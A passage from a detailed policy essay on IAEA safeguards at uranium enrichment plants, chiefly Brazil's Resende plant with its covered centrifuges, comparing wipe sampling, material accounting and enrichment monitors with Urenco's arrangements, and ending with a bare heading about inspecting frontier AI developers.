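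Deposits in the pipe are still a problem. According to PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), analysts can estimate the deposits' signal and subtract it, but this takes expert work and makes the result less certain. PNNL has built a prototype successor with two sets of detectors that view the pipe through different openings, so it can measure the gas and the deposits separately. PNNL is testing it at an IAEA centre in Britain, where the trial has to run for months so that deposits can build up. Urenco describes the centre as a decommissioned plant brought back into service to develop safeguards equipment.

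OLEM's other limitation is that it measures how enriched the gas is, not how much has passed, and better detectors will not solve this. Shoman and Honnold (2022) note in *Limitations for Data-driven Safeguards at Enrichment Facilities* that OLEM cannot guard against excess production. If an operator enriched undeclared feed to the usual 4 percent, the monitor would correctly report 4 percent.

### Why leaks leave evidence

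Wipe sampling works because no plant is perfectly sealed. Boyer and colleagues estimate that a large centrifuge plant loses around 0.1 kilograms of UF6 a year, mostly through small leaks, equipment failures and mistakes. The escaped gas reacts with moisture in the air to form particles of uranyl fluoride, about a thousandth of a millimetre across or smaller. The particles settle on floors, tools and pipes, and each has the same enrichment as the gas it came from.

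An operator can clean up, but probably can't remove every trace. Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's environmental sample laboratory, compared a nuclear plant to a kitchen where a speck of dust always remains. The IAEA says its instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium in a sample.

The IAEA introduced the method in the 1990s. At a new plant, inspectors first take a large set of samples to learn what is normal there, and later take one to three at a time. They choose places where gas is most likely to have escaped, such as pipe joints that staff open, cylinder connections, and the maintenance crew's carts and tools. In the cascade hall, they can take samples along the agreed LFUA route.

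### How inspectors take a wipe sample

Contamination is the main danger, and the inspectors are a likely source. An inspector who handled HEU at a research reactor the day before could carry particles into an enrichment plant on a sleeve. Inspectors therefore take wipe samples from their own clothes before they begin, so the laboratory can recognise any particles they brought in.

Inspectors work in pairs, both wearing gloves. One, the assistant, stays "clean", spreads aluminium foil over a flat surface and hands a cotton cloth to the other, the collector, who wipes the chosen spot. The collector drops the cloth into a small bag that the assistant holds open, and the assistant seals it inside a larger one. They take at least four cloths for each sample, and more if the state wants its own set. The work takes 15 to 30 minutes.

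Inspectors can use all the cloths in a sample to wipe one place or several. Wiping several places covers more of the plant with fewer laboratory tests, but inspectors then cannot tell which place a suspicious particle came from.

The samples go to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, which sends them on to other laboratories in its network. Some laboratories measure the uranium isotopes in individual particles. A particle above 20 percent enrichment would suggest that the plant had made HEU. The rarer isotopes can also suggest undeclared feed. For example, uranium-236 forms in reactors, so finding it at a plant that claims to use only natural uranium would need explaining.

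A laboratory can analyze the wipes within two weeks of receiving them, but a backlog may delay the results by more than a month. Boyer and colleagues estimate that shipping and analysis together take at least about a month, so the IAEA cannot routinely meet its one-month goal for HEU. They put the cost at about $1,000 per wipe.

Wipes reveal more about the machines than cylinder measurements do, though probably not much. A particle from the cascade hall may come from gas partway through the cascade and reveal an enrichment level that the owner would not publish. Some laboratory microscopes can identify elements besides uranium, so if a cloth rubbed on a centrifuge picked up traces of its metal, a laboratory could in principle identify them. An owner can reduce this risk by agreeing with inspectors that they will wipe pipes and floors rather than the machines.

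### The trial at Capenhurst

Urenco and the IAEA tested the method at E23, a new plant at Capenhurst that started up in late 1997. *Experience With Environmental Swipe Sampling In A Newly Built Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*, by Kuhn, Murakami and colleagues, describes five rounds of sampling. The first took place during commissioning, and the other four as Urenco started new cascades and raised the enrichment. The main aim was to find out whether wipes could detect each increase, and how quickly.

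At first the plant held only natural uranium. In the early months of production it enriched uranium to 3.4 percent, and later to a maximum of 5.1 percent. The IAEA and Urenco presented their results in 1999. According to Boyer and colleagues, the samples showed each step of the increase, and the IAEA could explain the particles that did not fit. Further studies in 2000 supported the findings.

This is good evidence that wipes can reveal what a plant has been making. The increases were small compared with the jump to HEU, and the samples still showed them. But the conditions were favourable. The building was new, Urenco was cooperating, and the IAEA knew what the plant was producing. The trial did not test whether inspectors would find traces that an operator had tried to remove.

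Old contamination can also mislead inspectors. In one case, they found particles of undeclared enriched uranium in a centrifuge plant, and the IAEA eventually traced them to a closed gaseous diffusion plant next door. The agency therefore treats a single odd particle as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of cheating.

Friend said in 2008 that if Urenco were making HEU, there would be "a very high chance" of finding out from environmental samples. Urenco had a reason to praise this method, since it required no permanent equipment on its pipes. But Urenco also knew where its own plants leaked, so it was well placed to judge how hard the traces would be to hide.

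### The filter at Shaanxi and its successors

At the Russian-built centrifuge plant in Shaanxi, China, the IAEA uses a Koshelev filter, a cellulose disc in a permanently installed holder. The disc is made of the same material inspectors use to wipe the inside of sealed radioactive chambers. It collects particles between visits, and the laboratory then analyses it much like a cloth. Boyer and colleagues do not say why Shaanxi needed its own method. One advantage for a secretive owner is that inspectors can collect the filter from an agreed place without wiping equipment around the machines.

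The operator knows where a fixed collector is and has plenty of time to interfere with it. American laboratories have tried to solve this with an electric air sampler about the size of a desktop computer. It draws in around 300 litres of air a minute, gives the particles an electric charge and catches them on plates. In a test at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the plates collected more than 1,000 times as much uranium as surfaces on which particles simply settled. The laboratories then built a version with sensors that record whether anyone has opened, moved or blocked it.

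The air sampler would give inspectors a series of dated samples, but most of the delay would remain if they still had to send the plates to a laboratory. Boyer and colleagues also describe an instrument, still under development in 2013, that would vaporise particles with a laser and measure their enrichment at the plant.

### Looking for cylinders behind Brazil's panels

At Resende, inspectors also had to rule out an undeclared cylinder connected to the cascade behind the panels. A cylinder of UF6 gives off far more radiation than a centrifuge, because it can contain tonnes of uranium while a centrifuge contains only a few grams.

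American laboratories helped ABACC and the IAEA make use of this difference. Raffo Caiado and McClelland-Kerr (2008), in *International Safeguards Technical Cooperation between the U.S. Department of Energy, Brazil, Argentina*, list three methods developed to find hidden cylinders during unannounced inspections:

- Inspectors scan for gamma rays from uranium.
- They count neutrons at places agreed in advance. UF6 gives off neutrons because radiation from uranium-234 strikes the fluorine around it, and neutrons pass through thin metal easily.
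- At randomly chosen places, they measure how many neutrons get through from one side to the other. A large object in the way changes the number.

All three produce counts rather than pictures, so an inspector could learn that something containing a lot of uranium stood behind a panel without learning the shape of a bearing. This avoids the problem Los Alamos had with radiography in the 1970s.

The inspections had to be unannounced because an operator with enough warning could remove a cylinder. ABACC had published this view well before the dispute at Resende. *Basic aspects of a safeguard approach for a gaseous diffusion enrichment plant* (1997) argued that safeguards at diffusion plants could rely mainly on announced inspections, while centrifuge plants needed unannounced ones "or equivalent tools" to check their design and operation.

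*Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (Peixoto, 2010) lists a gamma scanner, a flat neutron detector and surveillance cameras at Aramar, the navy's older plant, and a multi-camera system at the commercial plant in Resende. ABACC and the IAEA share this equipment, which saves money and spares the operator two sets of instruments. Each agency can also carry out unannounced inspections on its own. In December 2025, ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende.

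Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the tools work, because Raffo Caiado and McClelland-Kerr do not say how small a cylinder inspectors could find or how often they would mistake ordinary equipment for one. Shielding could weaken the signals, and uranium in nearby pipes and declared cylinders adds background radiation that inspectors have to allow for. Measuring both gamma rays and neutrons makes a cylinder harder to shield, because heavy metal that stops gamma rays lets many neutrons through, and the materials that stop neutrons best are bulky.

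## How much certainty is lost when the machines are covered?

In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, Palmer and Milhollin made the best-known case that the panels at Resende would leave inspectors unsure what the plant was doing. They argued that if the panels hid a supply of undeclared uranium, Brazil could stockpile enriched uranium while inspectors believed the plant was "less efficient than it really is". No rule required Brazil to produce a particular amount, so low output would not look like a violation.

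They also described material unaccounted for (MUF) as uranium that inspectors assume is stuck somewhere in the system. The amount had been small at the navy's pilot plant, but they argued that it could be "considerable" at Resende and that inspectors would have to judge whether it made sense.

Brazil's government called the article "pure fantasy", according to the magazine Brazzil. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Brazil* said the article presented a political argument as technical analysis. Neither reply addressed the two technical arguments. The accounting argument is weak, but the argument about hidden feed is much stronger.

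### How much declared uranium could go missing?

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines MUF as the difference between the uranium that the books say is present and the uranium that staff find when they take an inventory:

MUF = (opening inventory + uranium received − uranium shipped) − closing inventory

At a plant that handles gas, the result is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement contains some error. The IAEA expects the error at an enrichment plant to be 0.2 percent, the lowest for any type of plant on its list.

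The small plant in the worked example has the capacity that Palmer and Milhollin expected Resende to reach by 2010. Its feed contains 1,213 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, and an error of 0.2 percent on that amount is 2.4 kilograms. A Urenco plant of 4.5 million SWU a year would handle 45 times as much uranium, so the same percentage error would be about 110 kilograms, more than the 75 kilograms in a significant quantity of LEU.

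Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) obtained similar figures for model plants in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*. The error was 13 kilograms for a plant with a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, 76 kilograms at 3 million and 152 kilograms at 6 million.

MUF often exceeds the expected error even at plants where no material has been diverted, so the IAEA sets its alarm level higher. Boyer and colleagues put that level at three times the expected error. The IAEA has a 50 percent chance of detecting a loss of exactly that size.

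| Plant | Capacity (SWU a year) | Expected error (kg of uranium-235) | Alarm level (kg of uranium-235) | Alarm level (significant quantities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resende, first cascade | 20,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| Resende, as expected by 2010 | 100,000 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Resende, as expected by 2014 | 200,000 | 4.9 | 15 | 0.2 |
| Large Urenco plant | 4,500,000 | 109 | 328 | 4.4 |

Palmer and Milhollin were right that MUF would grow with the size of the plant, but even at 200,000 SWU it would be far too small to hide a significant quantity. At the Urenco plant, a missing significant quantity would be smaller than the ordinary error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, such a loss would set off the alarm only about 1 percent of the time. Accounting for declared uranium was therefore much more precise at Resende, with its panels, than at Urenco's plants.

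The alarm level reaches one significant quantity at a capacity of about 1 million SWU a year. In 1983, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project set the number of inspection visits for plants up to roughly that size. Urenco's plants have since grown to several times that capacity, so inspectors there depend more on seals, cameras and other checks.

The comparison assumes that Brazil could measure its uranium as well as the IAEA expects. A new plant might do worse, but its error would have to be ten times larger, about 2 percent, before the alarm level at 100,000 SWU reached a significant quantity. Inspectors also have to make their own measurements, because an owner could falsify the records. This checking is easier at a small plant, where inspectors could measure every one of the roughly fifty cylinders of feed, product and tails handled each year.

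An owner might try to divert a little material each year, staying below the alarm level. At 100,000 SWU, it would take about ten years to collect a significant quantity. But the IAEA can add up the MUF from successive years. Steady losses accumulate in that total while random errors partly cancel out, so the IAEA would probably detect the diversion in less than ten years.

Inspectors might be unable to directly measure the uranium stuck behind the panels. A significant quantity of LEU at 4 percent is 1,875 kilograms of uranium. If the plant had 2,000 machines of 50 SWU each and its owner blamed deposits for losing that much, nearly a kilogram would have to be stuck in each machine, which normally holds about 10 grams of gas. Nobody outside Brazil knew how many machines Resende would have, but the owner's claim would be hard to believe even with ten times as many.

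### Why does undeclared feed escape the accounts?

Undeclared feed does not change MUF, because neither the feed nor its product is recorded in the accounts. Inspectors could detect it from the accounts only by comparing declared production with what the plant could produce. This is why Palmer and Milhollin worried that the plant would merely look inefficient.

The capacity figure would have to be very accurate to be useful. Making one significant quantity of LEU at 4 percent takes about 9,900 SWU, which is half the yearly capacity of Resende's first cascade, a tenth that of a 100,000 SWU plant, and 0.2 percent that of the Urenco plant. An inspector would notice a discrepancy of half the capacity much sooner than one of a tenth, and would have no chance of noticing one of 0.2 percent, because a plant's output varies by more than that for innocent reasons.

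Seeing the centrifuges would help only a little. An inspector could count them and perhaps judge their length, but a machine's output also depends on how fast the rotor spins, which nobody can tell by looking at a closed casing. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists designs ranging from 2 SWU a year for an early machine of the type Pakistan used to 300 for an American experimental one. With a count and a rough idea of the machines' size, an inspector might have noticed if the first cascade at Resende had twice the capacity Brazil declared, but probably not if the difference was 10 percent.

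Covering the machines therefore reduced inspectors' certainty about capacity most at the smallest plants, which could make the least undeclared uranium.

A state would still need a secret plant to turn the extra LEU into bomb material. In one comparison by Cochran, a plant that started with uranium enriched to 4 percent needed a third as many centrifuges as one that started with natural uranium, so it would be easier to hide.

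### The same gap at plants without panels

Inspectors also had this problem at plants where they could see the machines, though Palmer and Milhollin presented it as a problem with Brazil's screen. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller, a physicist who studied the proliferation risks of centrifuges, as saying that the IAEA could not at the time verify the capacity an operator stated for a centrifuge plant. An operator could understate it and make extra LEU after the inspectors' monthly visit. Miller was writing about the Hexapartite approach in general, which applied to Urenco's plants.

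Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, two of whom worked for the IAEA, likewise wrote in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed, Product* (2009) that the 1983 approach did not address undeclared feed. So in 2004 the IAEA was asking Brazil to remove panels partly to guard against a kind of cheating that the agency's standard approach covered poorly everywhere.

One advantage of Urenco's plants was that inspectors could look for added pipes during LFUA visits. The panels in place at Resende in early 2004 would have made this check impossible.

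The IAEA's main answer was to combine random visits with the daily mailbox declarations. Inspectors had tried this at the Portsmouth gaseous diffusion plant in the 1990s, while its staff were diluting HEU, and later held a field trial at Urenco's plant in Gronau. Both trials succeeded, according to Boyer and colleagues, but because the plants were cooperating, the trials mainly showed that the procedure is practical. They could not measure how often inspectors would catch an owner who was trying to deceive them.

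Random visits also work better at small plants. If a plant of 100,000 SWU ran entirely on undeclared feed, it would take about 36 days to make a significant quantity of LEU. With six random visits a year, the chance of at least one falling in that period is just under even. A Urenco plant of 4.5 million SWU could make the same amount in less than a day, and the chance would fall to about 1 percent. The real odds of detection are better, because undeclared cylinders would have to arrive beforehand and leave afterwards, but inspectors at a large plant still need monitoring between visits.

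Boyer and colleagues therefore proposed monitoring the flow and enrichment of the gas in the pipes. They compared several systems for a plant of 3 million SWU. Under the standard approach, inspectors would have to check 406 of about 1,600 cylinders a year, and take laboratory samples from 109 of them, for a 50 percent chance of detecting a diversion. Pipe monitors, together with random visits and checks of the plant's design, would give much greater confidence that nobody was using undeclared feed. The IAEA could then accept a lower chance of detection from sampling and take only 24 laboratory samples. A more accurate system, which used the plant's own scales, would need 15 samples to keep the 50 percent chance of detection.

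But a flow monitor is much less accurate than a scale. The basic version that Boyer and colleagues considered had a systematic error of 2 to 6 percent. At a 100,000 SWU plant, a 2 percent error on the product is 15 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, well below a significant quantity. At a 4.5 million SWU plant, it is about 680 kilograms, or nine significant quantities. At a large plant, the monitor would probably be more useful for detecting gas flow when the operator had declared none.

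Boyer and colleagues wanted monitors that would do this without exposing the operator's equipment or operating conditions. They called such monitors "a huge step forward", but the monitors were still an aim in 2009. In 2016, Goldston and colleagues were still calling for someone to develop a reliable way to measure flow under IAEA seal. The IAEA was using random visits by then, which had narrowed the gap at Urenco's plants but not closed it.

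### What did the panels at Resende change?

Palmer and Milhollin's strongest point is that a monitor on the main pipes, even a perfect one, would miss uranium from a hidden supply connected beyond the monitor. Inspectors therefore also need to check the pipes themselves.

It applied to the panels as they stood in February 2004, but before the article appeared, Brazil had offered to uncover the pipes. Once inspectors could follow the pipes to and from the machines, a hidden connection would have had to fit entirely within the space still covered, and inspectors could scan that space for uranium. Outsiders can't tell how much doubt was left, but it was much less than the article suggested.

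For HEU, the panels made even less difference. Miller wrote that confidence in the IAEA's ability to detect it had "improved dramatically" since 1995 because of wipe samples, which inspectors can take without touching a centrifuge. In Brazil, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Inspection innovation*, inspectors also sample UF6 from both the process lines and cylinders, on routine and unannounced visits. The samples from the lines show what the plant is making at the time, even if inspectors can't see the machines.

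According to Squassoni and Fite, IAEA officials were reportedly confident that the approach for Resende was adequate. This is modest evidence, because the officials had just negotiated that approach and the report does not name them, but it fits the calculations. Squassoni and Fite also wrote that some experts doubted whether safeguards at any centrifuge plant could rule out undeclared activities, and that new methods had not worked particularly smoothly at plants in the European Union.

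### How quickly could a state make a bomb's worth of uranium?

Even reliable detection may come too late. The IAEA aims to detect HEU production within one month and diversion of LEU within a year, as Boyer and colleagues explain. It bases such goals partly on conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. That estimate is 3 to 12 months for LEU, one to three weeks for HEU in a chemical compound, and 7 to 10 days for HEU that is already metal.

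Cochran considered the estimate for metal realistic, because by his reckoning Los Alamos had made the last HEU parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. That made the one-month goal too slow, because a state could finish the parts before the IAEA noticed that the HEU existed. He thought even a shorter goal would not give the agency's staff and Board enough time to report to the Security Council, let alone give diplomats time to act.

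Goldston and colleagues estimated how fast a plant could make weapons-grade uranium if its owner had rearranged it for the purpose. Their figures start after that work is complete and the new arrangement is running steadily:

| Capacity (SWU a year) | Part of the plant making HEU | LEU in stock at the start | Weapons-grade uranium produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | All | One month's production | 1.7 significant quantities in 3 days |
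| 4 million | All | One month's production | 13 significant quantities in 3 days |
| 4 million | One eighth | None | 12 significant quantities a month |

They called the results only a qualitative guide. Rearranging the pipes would also take time, which would give inspectors another chance to notice. A later simulation by Goldston and colleagues again found timely detection difficult at large modern plants. Neither study assumed that the centrifuges were covered. The speed of production depends on the size of the plant and, above all, on the amount of LEU in stock. If output is scaled down in proportion, a plant of 100,000 SWU would produce only about a third of a significant quantity before a month's stock ran out.

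Cochran concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not have enrichment plants. His proposal would have closed Urenco's plants at Almelo and Gronau as well as Brazil's at Resende. His objection is to these states owning centrifuges, so letting inspectors see the machines would not resolve it.

The same is true of breakout, in which a state stops hiding what it is doing, expels the inspectors and uses its plant to make weapons material. North Korea did something similar with plutonium. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With the agency's equipment gone, North Korea could have separated weapons-grade plutonium within perhaps a few months, according to Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*. Other governments knew at once that inspections had stopped, and they did not need to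 see any machines to understand the danger. Seeing the machines earlier would not have kept the inspectors in the country.

After a breakout, covered machines would make it harder for other governments to estimate how long they had. They would know from the inspectors' last accounts how much LEU the state held, but they might have little more than the state's own declaration of the plant's capacity. If a plant declared at 100,000 SWU a year could do twice that, it would need about nine days instead of 18 to make one significant quantity of HEU from natural uranium.

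## Did the settlements last, and did other plants copy them?

Brazil opened the Resende plant on 6 May 2006, and there seems to have been no new public dispute over access since. Around then, an IAEA spokesman said the agency felt it had the access it needed, according to an AFP report in the Mail & Guardian. The Hexapartite terms have lasted longer. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the IAEA was using the same basic approach as in 1983, with a few small enhancements at Urenco's European plants.

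### Resende's slow growth

Palmer and Milhollin had expected Resende to reach 100,000 SWU a year by 2010. The state company INB started the seventh cascade only in 2018 and the tenth in November 2022. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Tenth centrifuge cascade is added at the Resende plant* (2022) puts the capacity of all ten at 50,000 SWU, half that of the small plant in the worked example. World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026) reports that Urenco is adding 700,000 SWU at its New Mexico site in eight cascades, which makes the average capacity of each larger than Resende's total.

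World Nuclear News' *Brazil increases uranium enrichment capacity* puts the capacity of a Resende cascade at 5,000 to 6,000 SWU. So the 20,000 SWU that Palmer and Milhollin attributed to the first cascade was probably the capacity of the first module, which has four cascades.

Their worry about "considerable" amounts of unaccounted-for uranium has had little chance to come true. At a capacity of 50,000 separative work units a year, the alarm level for material unaccounted for would be about 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235, a twentieth of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. To make a significant quantity from undeclared feed, Brazil would have to use a fifth of the plant's yearly capacity.

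Brazil has so far earned little from the secret either. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *INB completes first stage of uranium enrichment plant*, the ten cascades meet 70 percent of the demand of Angra 1, one of the country's two power reactors. Brazil buys the rest of its enrichment abroad. For years it sent uranium to Urenco, a competitor from which it was presumably hiding its centrifuges. In 2025 the Russian state company Rosatom won a tender for the work. The two sides enlarged the contract by a quarter in June 2026, according to Petronotícias' *Rússia assina acordo para aumentar processamento de urânio do Brasil em 25%*.

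INB wants to add thirty cascades, enough to supply both reactors by 2033 and a third reactor by 2037. It has hired Amazul, a state defence company, to do the engineering (World Nuclear News' *INB and Amazul sign contract for next Resende phase*). The basic design is due to be finished this year, according to Сечкин's *Восполнимый уран* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. But in May 2026 an INB manager told the newspaper Correio da Manhã (2026) that the company's projects still needed financing and regulatory progress. Thirty more cascades of the present size would bring Resende to 200,000 SWU, the figure Palmer and Milhollin had expected for 2014.

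It is not publicly known whether the navy built the redesigned casings that Squassoni and Fite reported as a condition for later modules. A vice-admiral from the navy's technology centre said in 2022 that the centrifuges' performance had improved over the life of the contract with INB. The later machines therefore probably differ from the early ones, though not necessarily in their casings.

Inspections appear to have become routine. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that its joint inspections with the IAEA, including unannounced and short-notice random ones, were successful that year, though this covers Argentina as well as Brazil. According to ABACC, a five-day joint course for inspectors in December 2025 began with classes at a safeguards laboratory in Rio de Janeiro and ended with practical work at Resende. The speakers included staff of INB and of the navy centre. ABACC (2021)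 describes a similar course four years earlier. The centrifuges' owner therefore now helps to train inspectors, which is decent evidence of good relations but doesn't show how much of the machines inspectors can see.

### Why Brazil still declines the Additional Protocol

Brazil (2026) told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 May that additional protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and that nobody may make them a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. Its representative gave three other reasons for leaving things as they are: the treaty requires only an ordinary safeguards agreement, Brazil already has two inspectorates that reinforce each other's work, and states with nuclear weapons cannot expect others to keep strengthening the rules while they fail to disarm.

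The legal point is correct. The argument about having two inspectorates is weaker, because ABACC and the IAEA mostly check the same declared places, while the protocol is largely meant to help the IAEA find undeclared ones. The statement cites only the IAEA's conclusion that nobody has diverted *declared* material.

Disarmament seems to be the main reason. Kassenova (2014) reached that view in *An Evolving Identity* after two years of conversations with Brazilian officials, industry representatives and academics. The grievance predates the dispute at Resende. As Morrison recounts, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained around the time he won the presidency in 2002 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left Brazil with a slingshot against other countries' cannon.

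Fear of industrial espionage has also mattered, though probably less over time. In 2004 Amorim, the foreign minister, said he was delaying signing the protocol to protect technology. *Brazil's Nuclear Posture Under Bolsonaro*, by Spektor, Kassenova and Perez Florentino (2019), reports that some Brazilians denounced foreign pressure to sign as an attempt to get a look at the centrifuges. But it also reports that naval leaders and scientists had begun to say, in informal conversations, that Brazil could sign and still keep its secrets.

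The navy owns the centrifuge design, so its opinion on this should count for a lot, even if it also hoped to improve its reputation abroad while it built a nuclear submarine. Seven years later, Brazil still has not signed. If secrecy had been the main obstacle, the navy's change of mind would probably have made more difference.

The fear has some basis, however. The protocol requires a state to declare where it makes centrifuge rotors or assembles centrifuges, and inspectors may ask to visit those places. Brazil has a centrifuge production plant at Aramar. Rotors and bearings are in the open in a workshop, so staff would have far more to hide there than in a cascade hall. Signing would reveal little more at Resende, where inspectors already go and where Brazil would gain a right to managed access.

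### Did Iran ask for the same terms?

Palmer and Milhollin had warned that Iran could demand whatever Brazil received. Iran does not seem to have done so publicly. It could have raised Resende in private, but there is no sign that it won similar terms. In 2016 the IAEA chose Natanz for its first OLEM, which monitors enrichment more closely than anything reported at Resende.

There are three likely reasons. The terms at Resende are secret, so Iran could not quote them. Iran's early centrifuges came from the Khan network, which made it hard to present them as an invention that needed protection. And Iran's quarrels with the IAEA were about undeclared work and sanctions, so panels were a minor matter by comparison. Even when Brazil and Turkey mediated for Iran in 2010, the resulting declaration was about a nuclear fuel swap, which soon fell through.

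The demand that Palmer and Milhollin predicted has not surfaced in more than twenty years. This doesn't prove they were wrong to worry, because Iran might have cited Resende more if it had wanted to keep inspectors away from its machines in particular.

Brazil itself has reused the principle for the fuel of its planned submarine. Its four-party agreement provides for "special procedures" for such fuel, but no state without nuclear weapons has ever put naval fuel under safeguards. According to Spektor and colleagues, Brazil wants to hide the composition and quantity of the fuel and the submarine's movements. Since 2022, Brazil has been consulting the IAEA and ABACC on procedures that would protect this information and still let the IAEA give assurance that no uranium has gone missing. This is much the same bargain as in 2004, but harder to keep because inspectors cannot easily visit a submarine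 at sea.

### Running a machine without knowing its design

Urenco's governments wanted to place centrifuges in countries outside the original partnership without revealing how to make them. The Treaty of Washington, signed in 1992, covered a plant in the United States. The Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005, brought in France as part of the deal with Areva. Under both treaties, the new host accepted the Treaty of Almelo's basic conditions of peaceful use, international safeguards and protection of classified information.

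A host country can accept such terms because running a centrifuge takes different knowledge from building one. The supplier makes the machines in its own workshops and delivers them closed. The plant's staff need to know what gas pressure, temperature and flow the machines require and how to respond to alarms, but not how to form or balance the rotor. Engineers call a device a black box when people use it knowing only its inputs and outputs.

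In France, Urenco and Areva's joint venture makes the centrifuges, and the plant's operator is its customer. In New Mexico, a Urenco subsidiary runs the plant, so the technology stays within the company.

Resende works in a similar way inside a single country. Spektor and colleagues report that the navy leases its centrifuges to INB "under black-box conditions", decides who has access to the enrichment operation, and appoints the INB official in charge of it. Kassenova described Brazil as the only state without nuclear weapons whose military leases enrichment technology to a civilian programme. Brazil's conduct in 2004 looks a little less suspicious because the navy was also keeping the centrifuge design from the Brazilian company that used the machines.

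The black box protects the centrifuge design but doesn't prevent misuse. An operator who doesn't know how the centrifuges are built can still use undeclared feed or make HEU, so inspectors have the same work to do at these plants as at any other.

It may also protect the design less well over time, since the host has thousands of the machines on its territory for decades. Treaties, guards and the supplier's staff can discourage people from opening one, but a determined government could probably open one anyway. Russia took this risk when it supplied complete centrifuges for the plant in Shaanxi, where the IAEA uses its special filter. China has since developed its own centrifuges and is building plants quickly. *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China began work in late 2024 on two more large plants, one of them in Shaanxi, which could start operating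 as early as the end of 2026. Outsiders don't know how much, if anything, Chinese engineers learned from the Russian machines.

### Urenco's objections in New Mexico

France and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA chooses which of their plants to inspect. Euratom inspects France's civilian plants in any case, but the New Mexico plant has no second inspectorate. A few months before that plant's planned start in 2009, the IAEA had still not decided whether to inspect it.

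The US Mission in Vienna's diplomatic cable *IAEA/Safeguards* (2009) describes the talks. IAEA officials set three conditions: the United States would pay, the safeguards would cover the whole plant, and the agency would learn something it could use elsewhere, for example in Iran. Five years earlier, critics had feared that leniency in Brazil would spread to Iran. The IAEA now hoped to use the New Mexico plant to make safeguards stricter elsewhere. Olli Heinonen, its head of safeguards, still wanted to be free to decide country by country which tools to use.

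Peter Friend, who was in charge of safeguards at Urenco, called the IAEA's proposals "a long shopping list". He rejected none of them outright, but he had reservations:

| IAEA proposal | Friend's response |
|---|---|
| Use the plant's own scales without an inspector present | Probably feasible |
| Put enrichment monitors on pipes shared by several cascades | Expensive and not very accurate; Urenco might allow direct measurement of the gas instead |
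| Use readings from the plant's mass spectrometers, which measure enrichment precisely | Unsure that Urenco would share them |
| Collect daily mailbox declarations | The data should stay at the plant and not go to Vienna |

Friend also warned that instruments able to detect the loss of one significant quantity a year might reveal classified data on the centrifuges' performance. This objection is serious because instruments that could detect so small a loss at a large plant would measure its whole output almost as precisely, which would bring an inspector close to knowing the output per machine. The owners had worried mostly about what inspectors would see in 1983, but by 2009 the inspectors' instruments were becoming good enough to reveal a secret from outside the hall.

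He also complained that Urenco was being treated unfairly. Of the four companies that sold enrichment internationally, he said, only Urenco was under IAEA safeguards, and the IAEA was not considering the plants that two competitors planned to build in the United States. The Hexapartite governments had promised equal terms for any plant under inspection, but that did little for Urenco when its competitors were not inspected.

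Urenco also stood to gain, because the IAEA thought the new methods could cut inspections at its European plants by 40 percent, from about 120 inspector-days a year, and that its New Mexico plant would need only 30 inspector-days. Iran's Natanz plant later received an enrichment monitor of the kind the IAEA had proposed, the OLEM.

### The IAEA's advice on covering equipment

In its 2019 guide for plant builders, the IAEA says designers may consider "shrouding", such as curtains or covers, only where keeping inspectors out of a location cannot adequately protect the secret. It prefers inspection routes planned in advance, from which inspectors can see the pipes they need to check but not the sensitive equipment.

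Much of the advice is about making such a route work. Designers should put gas sampling points where inspectors can reach them, have as few openings into the process area as possible, and avoid the need for portable equipment along the route. Keeping the hall tidy also helps, because clutter makes an extra pipe or cylinder harder to notice.

The guide suggests an access panel wherever a pipe has to run through a closed space, with a sensor that alerts the IAEA if anyone opens the panel. It also says the pipe inside should be continuous and have no valves, so that nobody can add or remove gas there. This would answer Palmer and Milhollin's objection about a hidden connection fairly well, provided inspectors had checked the space before it was closed.

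Brazil's original panels at Resende would not have met this advice, because they hid the pipes, but the arrangement of November 2004 comes much closer. Brazil could also argue that no route would have kept its bearings out of sight. Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States all helped the IAEA prepare the guide, which suggests that owners with different histories could accept it. But the guide has no legal status, and a state that prefers panels can still ask for them.

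The guide also recommends settling these questions before construction, when moving a pipe or a sampling point costs little. At Resende, Brazil had built first and settled them afterward.

### A retired plant for practice

New inspectors need to train in a real cascade hall, and new instruments have to be tested on real pipes, but owners have little reason to offer a working plant for either. Urenco and its partners have therefore reopened a retired centrifuge plant at Capenhurst as a centre for both. Urenco's *Centre of excellence for non-proliferation and safeguards announced* (2024) calls it the only facility of its kind. Urenco owns the centre and runs the project with the IAEA and the British, Dutch, German and American governments.

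The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, unveiled a plaque there in August 2024, and Urenco planned to have the centre fully operational in 2025. By 2026 it was in use for at least one long trial, which involved the American prototype that may replace OLEM.

A retired plant suits the owner because a mistake there cannot interrupt production, and its older centrifuges are presumably less valuable to a competitor. Engineers can also find faults there, such as CEMO's false alarms, before they cast suspicion on a working plant. Brazil has only one commercial enrichment plant, so inspectors who train at Resende train in a plant that is making fuel.

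## What would inspectors of frontier AI need to see, and what would developers hide?

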